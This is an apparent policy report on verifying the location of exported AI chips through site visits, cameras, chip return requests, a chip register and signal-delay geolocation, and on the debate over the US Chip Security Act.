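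The cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not for sale. Avellar and Grunewald think a commercial model from the Swedish company Axis looks suitable, but they could not confirm that it records time and location in the way they want. They give no price for a full system, but if each camera cost $5,000, 40 cameras would cost $200,000, or 0.1 per cent of the value of 500 servers at $400,000 each. Someone would also have to review the footage, though software could flag the moments when a server leaves its rack.

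Replicas cannot be distinguished from real servers on camera. Cameras are therefore useful mainly after an inspector has tested the machines, when footage can show that the tested machines have stayed in their racks. If recording starts after the real servers have been removed, the footage can show replicas indefinitely. The signature on the video proves which device sent it, but not that the scene was genuine. Avellar and Grunewald consider AI-generated video a significant threat to remote inspections.

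Fixed cameras have been rated as intrusive only during installation. That rating seems too generous, because the cameras would film staff and other customers' equipment every day for years. An operator could reduce the intrusion by keeping the monitored servers in a separate room.

### Video walkthroughs directed by the auditor

If an operator refuses permanent cameras, the auditor can inspect the site over a video call, directing a member of staff who carries the camera. The tour covers the outside of the building, the server rooms, the rack labels and the screens of the management system. The auditor may ask to see a particular serial number or have a rack opened, and then compares what they see with the inventory and the export papers.

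The auditor can check that the video is live by asking staff to hold up a code or do an unexpected task. This defeats a prerecorded video. It is less reliable against software that alters video in real time, which could add the code to the picture and is improving. Signed times and locations make forgery harder but, as Avellar and Grunewald accept, do not rule it out.

With less travel, an auditor in Singapore could do several walkthroughs in a day and revisit a site the following week for almost nothing, whereas a BIS officer might need several days for one trip. Each walkthrough takes an hour or two of the site staff's time.

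An auditor inspecting by video call cannot lift a server or smell fresh glue on a label, and depends on the person holding the camera. In the Super Micro case, that person might have been Sun. The method would be much better if the auditor read out a random number during the call and had a chip sign it. A replica would fail that test, but the video would still be the auditor's only evidence of which building the chip was in.

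### Sending chosen chips to a US office

BIS could also check chips without entering the building. It would select serial numbers at random and order the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and return it within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, such as FedEx or DHL, so that the shipping record shows where the parcel started.

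A replica is of little use against such a request, because American staff would examine the chip on their own bench and could run the attestation test for as long as they liked. Sending a different genuine chip with the right label would also fail, because its key would not match.

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a CNAS working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, calculated that if smugglers had taken 10,000 of 1 million controlled chips abroad, 229 requests would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. BIS would need about 460 requests a year to have that chance in every six-month period. The number rises in proportion to the stock of chips, to around 5,000 a year for 10 million. That is more than three times the number of checks BIS made for all goods in either 2022 or 2023.

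The calculation assumes that staff recognise every substitute. If they recognised only half, they would need twice as many requests for the same confidence. The calculation also leaves out honest mistakes. If smugglers have taken 1 per cent of the chips, 460 requests will turn up four or five missing ones. If 1 per cent of honest owners miss the deadline because of a holiday or a lost parcel, they will add about as many failures. BIS would have to investigate each failure before accusing anybody.

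CNAS estimated the cost at $200 per request, plus about $10.8 million a year for staff in 30 offices, equipment and 100 spare chips to lend to owners. The total works out to nearly $22,000 per request at 500 requests a year, and about $2,400 at 5,000. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, which would avoid most of the fixed cost.

Removing a chip is inconvenient for the owner, but data centres already remove chips that fail. CNAS expected about 100 in every 2,000 to need replacing each year, whereas BIS would request only one. Later evidence suggests a lower replacement rate. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found a rate of 0.45 per cent a year, or nine in 2,000. At that rate, the requests would add about a ninth to the number of chips removed, which is still a small burden. The burden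 would be greater for Nvidia's large rack systems, in which GPUs share a board with other processors, because the owner might have to send the whole board.

The 48-hour deadline is the weakest part of the plan. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so the deadline may not be short enough by itself. CNAS assumed that nobody could get a chip back from China in time without great difficulty or a high risk of detection. BIS could also require the courier to collect the chip from the declared data centre, and could ask for 20 chips from one site at once. US posts would need secure storage and trained staff, which they do not have now.

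### How Avellar and Grunewald rate the methods

In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald rated the methods by how reliably each would detect a violation:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | High | Invasive | Established | Establishes what is there on one day |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Relatively established | Cannot tell a replica from a server |
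| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established | Operator's staff hold the camera |
| Request to send in chips | High | Relatively invasive | Novel | Chip might return from elsewhere before the deadline |

The last column is not part of their rating. They did not rate attestation separately, because they treat it as part of other methods.

Avellar and Grunewald considered three kinds of opponent: well-funded groups linked to a state, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. A method rated "high" would be difficult for all three to evade. A method rated "medium" gives meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated opponent could get round it. The ratings are their own judgement, as they state, and do not come from field trials.

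A "high" rating is fair for a visit in which the inspector tests the machines, but too generous for one like the alleged visit in December 2025 if the officer only compared labels with papers. The rating is also of little use for judging what happens between visits, when smugglers reportedly removed DeepSeek's servers. The other high rating, for return requests, is more speculative because nobody has used the method to enforce export controls.

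BIS could replace some of this judgement with evidence at little cost by hiding replicas among genuine servers in an American data centre, sending in officers who do not know where the replicas are, and counting how many they find. If the officers recognised all of 30 replicas, BIS could be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten. The replicas from the Super Micro case would be ideal once the courts no longer need them.

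### When inspectors arrive

Even a perfect test finds nothing wrong if the inspector visits before the servers are removed. Suppose inspectors visit a site at random times, on average once a year, and the site is empty for three months. The chance of at least one visit during those months is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 per cent. With an average of four visits a year it is 63 per cent, and with twelve it is 95 per cent.

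The chance of catching replicas also depends on how reliably the test detects them. Suppose the operator has replaced one server in ten with a replica for three months, and an inspector comes once a year and tests 30 servers. If the test detects every replica, the inspector has about a 21 per cent chance of catching the substitution. If it detects only one replica in ten, the chance is 6 per cent.

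Servers sent to China are unlikely to come back, so the site may stay empty for much longer than three months. If it does, the chance of a visit rises to 63 per cent after one year and 86 per cent after two. By then, though, the buyer in China has had most of the benefit of the chips. To catch a tenant who rents a hall for three months and then disappears, BIS needs to make its second visit within weeks of the first.

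Inspections can be much less useful when they are announced. If inspectors come every March, the operator can empty the hall in April and has eleven months to prepare for the next visit. An unpredictable date with two weeks' notice is better, but how much better depends on what the inspector checks. Two weeks may be enough to fill a warehouse with boxes that satisfy an inspector who reads labels. If the inspector uses attestation, the operator has to bring the actual servers back from China, past customs officers on both sides. A good test therefore makes advance notice less harmful, which is useful because BIS usually has to give some.

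BIS could also require short-notice inspections in its licences. To buy 500 servers, an operator in Johor might have to agree to admit an inspector within 24 hours. The Malaysian government would also have to agree to these inspections.

### A register of chips and their locations

These methods, like a count of serial numbers, need a list of which chips should be where. An attestation reply identifies a chip but not the hall it belongs in, and BIS cannot pick a random chip to check without a list.

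Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023), in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, proposed a chip register. Sellers would report each controlled chip to BIS by its unique number, along with any second-hand sales, losses and destroyed chips. BIS would then check that the registered owners actually had a random sample of the chips. They estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would cost less than $5 million. Three months later, CNAS estimated $11.8 million for the same number, so the lower figure may be too low.

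BIS could start the register without a new law. In a 2023 paper, CNAS proposed making reporting a condition of export licences, as BIS already does for certain powerful computers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposed that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would keep the register up to date.

Owners would have to report resales to the register. Dishonest owners would not, but the last registered owner would remain answerable for the chip. If Company-1 had resold a server without reporting it, it would still have had to produce that server when BIS asked. A register could also help to estimate smuggling. If it listed 10 million chips and 5 per cent had gone to China, inspectors who asked to see 460 chips chosen at random would find about 23 missing, give or take nine. That would be much firmer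 evidence than Epoch AI's informed guess about the share of smuggling that investigators have detected.

Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department clear authority to keep such a record. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, would let the department record the location and current user of each exported AI chip and require anyone involved in making, selling or guarding the chips to supply the information. It would also require some way of verifying that exported chips have not gone to forbidden countries, and regular site audits could meet that requirement. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had included the Chip Security Act in its final version of the annual defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass it within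 days.

The June text does not require the department to cover chips inside the United States, and smugglers have already used this gap. Alan Hao Hsu told Lenovo that his first 60 boards were for an American user, so a register limited to exports would not have included them.

The chip industry is the main opponent of the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia says publicly that its chips should have no "backdoors", "kill switches" or "spyware". The Center for AI Safety Action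 Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out requiring a kill switch.

These objections apply to features inside the chip, which a register does not need. It could be a database of numbers that manufacturers already print on their products. The better objections to a register concern the data it would hold. Cloud companies may not want the US government to know how many chips they own and where, and a leak would reveal this to their competitors. Some countries restrict the transfer of such data abroad. Buyers who dislike the reporting might choose chips from another country. Huizenga's text addresses these objections by directing the department to work out how the rules apply under foreign privacy laws, and by allowing it to waive the rules under certain conditions if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

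Cost is a weak objection. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected companies to have the information readily available. It estimated that an earlier version of the bill would require ten more staff at BIS and $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That sum covers rules, licences and reports to Congress, but not embassy staff to examine chips. CNAS's programme would need about $11 million a year for those staff.

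### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares keeping track of AI chips with controls on the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. The methods are similar in several ways. A state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the declaration gives inspectors a register. Inspectors also measure the material itself, whose radiation is about as hard to imitate as a chip's secret key. Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and on cameras housed in containers that reveal tampering.

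In the 1980s, inspectors regularly and accurately checked the nuclear fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but missed the secret weapons programme in other buildings at the same site and elsewhere. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors had far greater powers and even put remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. The IAEA has since obtained the right in many countries to visit undeclared places at short notice, sometimes within 24 hours.

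BIS has no treaty giving it such rights, and its inspectors deal with private companies that can close or move within months. They could also repeat the IAEA's mistake, because even attestation from every chip in Megaspeed's halls would not reveal servers bought for Megaspeed in another company's name. If the manufacturer had registered those servers to the other company, BIS could ask that company to produce them.

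## Locating chips by signal delay

Servers can be moved after an inspector has tested them. Delay-based location verification is a way to keep checking where they are from a distance. A running chip with an internet connection can answer a message, and the time it takes to answer limits how far it can be from the sender. Of the methods Avellar and Grunewald assess, this is the only one they rate as both highly effective and not invasive.

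Satellite navigation is more precise than signal delay, often to within a few metres. But its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and an owner can falsify the position a device reports, as Brass and Aarne explain in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the research group where Grunewald works. With signal delay, someone other than the owner takes the measurement.

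### How a landmark server times a reply

Suppose a company has 500 AI servers in a hall in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, is in Singapore. The landmark sends one of the chips a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as it would for an inspector on a site visit, and returns the signature. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, then checks it. Because the number is new, the signature cannot be a recording, so the message must have travelled to the key and back in the measured time.

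Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most half of that on the way out, so the chip's distance *d* from the landmark is limited:

*d* ≤ 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* km

Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there to a landmark in Singapore takes at least about 26 milliseconds, while one from Johor can take only a few. If the reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km of the landmark, and no part of China is that close to Singapore.

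In a later implementation guide, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest result. A busy network can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance from the landmark.

Most AI chips cannot manage an internet connection by themselves, so the server's main processor relays messages between the chip and the landmark. The processor must not hold a copy of the chip's key, because it could then answer without the chip, and the landmark would locate the processor instead.

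### Why a slow reply proves little

Replies can be slow for many reasons besides distance. In an example IAPS gives from real network data, a message takes about 356 milliseconds to go from Seoul to Shanghai and back, slightly longer than a round trip to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

Brass and Aarne also compare two chips that respond to a landmark in Osaka. The first is in Tokyo, and its signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. It must therefore be within 933 km of Osaka, which makes a location in China implausible. The second is in Shanghai, and its signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way. That puts it within 4,848 km, more than three times the true distance. A circle of that radius includes both Shanghai and Tokyo, so a chip in Tokyo with a poor connection could have produced the same result. The landmark operator would have a reason to investigate the second chip,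 but no proof that it was in China.

A regulator therefore needs a fast reply at least once in a while, and can treat the lack of one as an open question. How fast it has to be depends on where the landmark is:

| Landmark | Nearest Chinese province | Approximate distance | Reply that rules out China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | under 20 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | Yunnan | 800 km | under 8 milliseconds |
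| Taipei | Fujian | 170 km | under 1.7 milliseconds |

The method suits Malaysia and Singapore well, because an ordinary connection to a nearby landmark should easily meet the limit. It is much harder to use in Taiwan. The time a chip takes to sign counts as travel time, so if signing took two milliseconds, no chip in Taiwan could pass, even one in the same building as the landmark. A regulator could measure the signing time and subtract it, but would have to be sure that no chip could sign faster. The implementation guide recommends placing landmarks especially close together around Taiwan and suggests adding authenticated satellite signals near borders.

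With several landmarks, the operator can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. The operator can make the circles smaller by first timing signals between the landmarks to learn how long messages usually take in that region. The guide suggests a distance limit that holds for about 95 per cent of these measurements. This limit is tighter than 100*t* km but will sometimes be wrong, so it is better for choosing whom to inspect than for accusing anyone.

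### Tests and accuracy

Researchers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100, although Avellar and Grunewald call that prototype "rudimentary" and give no accuracy for it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the method on rented cloud GPUs, comparing the measured delays with the true site and 11 false ones around the world. The delays fitted the true site and ruled out nine of the false ones. They also fitted the other two, so the method could not have exposed an owner who falsely named either.

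That test used public measurement stations as landmarks. Of the 169 that responded, one seemed impossibly close to the GPU because its operator had registered the wrong location. The researchers could discard it because its measurement conflicted with all the others. With only one or two landmarks in a country, a similar mistake would be harder to notice.

Studies of ordinary computers have produced more precise results. The implementation guide cites Kohls and Diaz (2022), who achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues (2024), who achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. Networks in Southeast Asia may be less direct, since some providers route domestic traffic through another country. BIS could cheaply check the accuracy there by testing chips in a few Malaysian and Thai data centres whose locations it already knows.

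Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that signal delay can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is easily enough to tell Johor from Guangzhou. But a circle of that radius around a hall in Johor Bahru covers most of Singapore, so the method could miss a transfer between Malaysia and Singapore, which has generally needed a licence since November 2026. It also could not show that an operator had moved servers to another building in the same city.

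### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million, and that a network of landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In a much lower 2024 estimate for IAPS, Brass and Aarne thought a system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The number of landmarks may explain much of the difference. Brass and Aarne assumed several dozen at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty would cost no more than $325,000 a year to run. At the same rates, a network as dense as the one in the American study, with 450 landmarks, would cost $0.9 million to $2.9 million a year, not including staff to follow up suspicious results. The higher estimate is therefore safer for budgeting.

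Even $12.5 million is only about the price of 31 AI servers at $400,000 each. The cost also rises slowly with the number of chips, because one landmark can check many of them. Grunewald estimated that private inspections would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $25 million for ten million chips, whereas the same landmarks could probably serve ten million chips with some extra capacity. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) also concludes that signal timing is more cost-effective than physical inspection and scales better. It recommends a central timing system, with inspectors to investigate the leads it produces.

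### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has its own location software, called Fleet Intelligence. The company announced it in December 2025 in a post on its website that described the software as "Opt-In". It became generally available at no charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Customers can use it to monitor the health of their GPUs and check them for tampering. It estimates where the GPUs are from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

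On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's stated aim was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". The neoclouds will use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

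The requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, so it addresses a real weakness. But Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or what will happen to operators that refuse, Voltgrid News reports. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, while Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary alone imported about 136,000.

Nvidia supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the two newest generations. Those generations include the B300s in the Taiwanese case and the GB300s that Megaspeed imported, but not the H100s and H200s that Alan Hao Hsu admitted exporting. Since researchers have made the method work on an H100, Nvidia could perhaps extend it to older chips, but their owners would have to install the update.

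Nvidia also has a conflict of interest if it runs the system, since it may lose a customer over a suspicious result. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks. It also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. A chip register would give that organisation the list it needs.

### Boxed and silent chips

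Signal delay can locate a chip only if the chip is powered on and connected to a network. The method therefore cannot locate servers packed on an aircraft or in a warehouse, and it could not have been used to check the 2,107 units that Super Micro's auditor was supposed to inspect in August 2025. But if Company-1 had been required to connect its servers within, say, 60 days of delivery, their failure to respond would have prompted questions months earlier about where they were.

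US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in selected chip shipments, according to two people with direct knowledge of the practice. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* summarises their account. The trackers are used only in shipments already under investigation, so they can help agents follow up a suspicion but cannot monitor the whole trade.

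Once a smuggled server reaches China, its new owner has no reason to let it contact a landmark. The usual sign of diversion would therefore be a chip that stops responding, not one that responds slowly from Shenzhen. Chips also stop responding when they break, when the operator turns them off, or when someone changes a firewall setting. If 1 per cent of a million chips were unreachable on a given day, that would be 10,000 chips. BIS made only about 1,500 end-use checks a year in 2022 and 2023, so it could not send an officer to look for each one.

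Patterns of missed replies are more useful. In the American supercomputing study described earlier, 0.45 per cent of chips needed replacing each year. At that rate, a hall with 4,000 chips would lose about 18 a year, scattered over many servers. If all 4,000 stopped replying in the same week, broken hardware could not be the reason. A power failure or network fault might be, but the operator could then show an auditor the servers within a day or two. Delay timing would be particularly useful for detecting cases like the dismantled data centres in The Information's report, because the landmark's operator would have noticed within days that the chips had stopped replying.

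Locating chips by signal delay would work only if the rules attached consequences to a failure to respond. An operator that may ignore a landmark's requests indefinitely can sell its servers and claim that a firewall is blocking the replies. A reasonable rule might allow each chip to go two weeks without responding before the operator had to explain, with an immediate inquiry if a large share of a site's chips stopped responding at once.

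### Keys, landmarks and distorted timing

The method locates the secret key, so it fails if someone can copy the key out of the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary who has the hardware may be able to extract it. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences instead, and their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of the GPUs in small tests. This technique would need much larger trials before anyone relied on it to tell one chip from a million others. Another option, recommended in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), is better physical protection of the key.

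Landmarks also need protection. IAPS cites a study in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent location by about 700 km. A shift of that size would matter in Taiwan or northern Thailand, but it is much less than the distance from Guangzhou to Singapore. Brass and Aarne also worry about landmarks inside China, where the government could get access to them, though a regulator that only wants to know whether a chip is still in Malaysia does not need landmarks in China.

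An owner could also try to distort the timing. Adding delay is easy, but it only enlarges the circle, so it doesn't help the owner prove that the chip is where it should be. Speeding up a reply takes special connections and considerable effort, and the signal still can't travel faster than light. A cautious regulator could base its limits on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, instead of the speed in fibre. This would lower the limit for a landmark in Singapore from 20 milliseconds to about 13, which a chip in Johor should still meet comfortably.

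The implementation guide overstates the system's security when it says that common ways of altering delays "cannot defeat" it. Avellar and Grunewald accept that evasion is possible, and Brass and Aarne expect sophisticated opponents to succeed. Most smugglers would probably find it simpler to unplug the chip, which is another reason to take it seriously when a chip stops responding.

Like a site visit, signal timing cannot show who is using a chip.

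### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, nine days after prosecutors filed the Super Micro indictment. The indictment gave the bill "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Legis1 counted 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats among the bill's backers.

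Its supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text also contains two other bills on technology exports to China. The Act was not yet law as of 9 December, because both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

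The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to act, but an August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), allowed a year. Within that year, the department would have to require a mechanism "that permits location verification, using technology that is feasible and appropriate" at the time of enactment. The requirement would apply before anyone exported or re-exported a covered chip or transferred it within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad could therefore stay unchanged until someone moved or sold them.

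This wording does not require signal timing. The June 2026 text also left room for regular site audits. CSET favours such flexibility at first, so that companies can try different methods before BIS decides whether to make one standard. The risk is that sellers will choose whichever method finds the fewest problems. BIS could reduce this risk by planting known failures during the trial period and comparing how many each method detects.

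### The arguments over compulsory tracking

Supporters mainly argue that BIS cannot enforce its rules without knowing where the chips are. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said the Act would "make it harder to steal from us", according to Capitol Releases. The conservative Heritage Foundation also published a case for it, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). Some backers have a commercial interest, including companies that track sensitive shipments (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*) and GeoComply, a location-checking company that co-published a paper in February 2026 urging Congress to pass the Act.

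Nvidia has been more willing to offer the technology than to accept a law requiring it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) cites Representative Bill Foster as saying that Nvidia staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed tracking with them, but never put it in writing. Nvidia now makes its own software compulsory for some customers, so it can hardly share its trade association's doubts about whether tracking is feasible. It could still fairly argue that its own software is easier to fix or withdraw than a legal requirement, and that the law would also cover chip makers with no comparable system.

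Some opponents object on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips. Any new firmware can contain mistakes, and a mistake shared by millions of chips would be serious. But a chip only has to sign a number to answer a landmark. Outsiders don't need to be able to send it commands, and the keys and update systems already exist. Independent testing before release would be more proportionate than abandoning the idea.

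Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. They have an obvious interest in opposing a measure that would make smuggling harder, but their suspicion has some basis in what the method's advocates have written. Brass and Aarne discuss chips that would stop working, or work more slowly, if nobody could verify their location, and the implementation guide calls such features "powerful compliance incentives". Nvidia said at launch that its software had no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025). The Act's supporters point out that the bill would not require one either, though a foreign buyer may still worry that a later Congress will.

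Privacy is easier to protect. A landmark's measurements reveal roughly where a chip is but nothing about the model or data on it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that operators already collect more revealing information, such as each GPU's power consumption and temperature. But a company that collects such data itself may still not want a US agency to know how many chips it has in each city. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the chip measures its own distance from the landmarks and proves only that it is in a permitted area. BIS would then learn that a chip was outside China but not which city it was in.

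The remaining dispute is whether location checks would reduce American chip sales. Buyers who distrust American tracking might choose Chinese chips, and Parameter's *Can New Tracking Software End the $160 Million Smuggling Crisis* reports that the Chinese government has already stopped some technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after security reviews. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the opposite elsewhere. It argues that without location checks BIS must either restrict whole countries, which drives customers towards Chinese suppliers, or approve exports and accept more smuggling. That argument became stronger in November 2026, when sales to Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore began to need licences. An honest operator in Johor might gladly accept location checks in return for faster approval of its orders, but neither the Act nor the November rule promises this.
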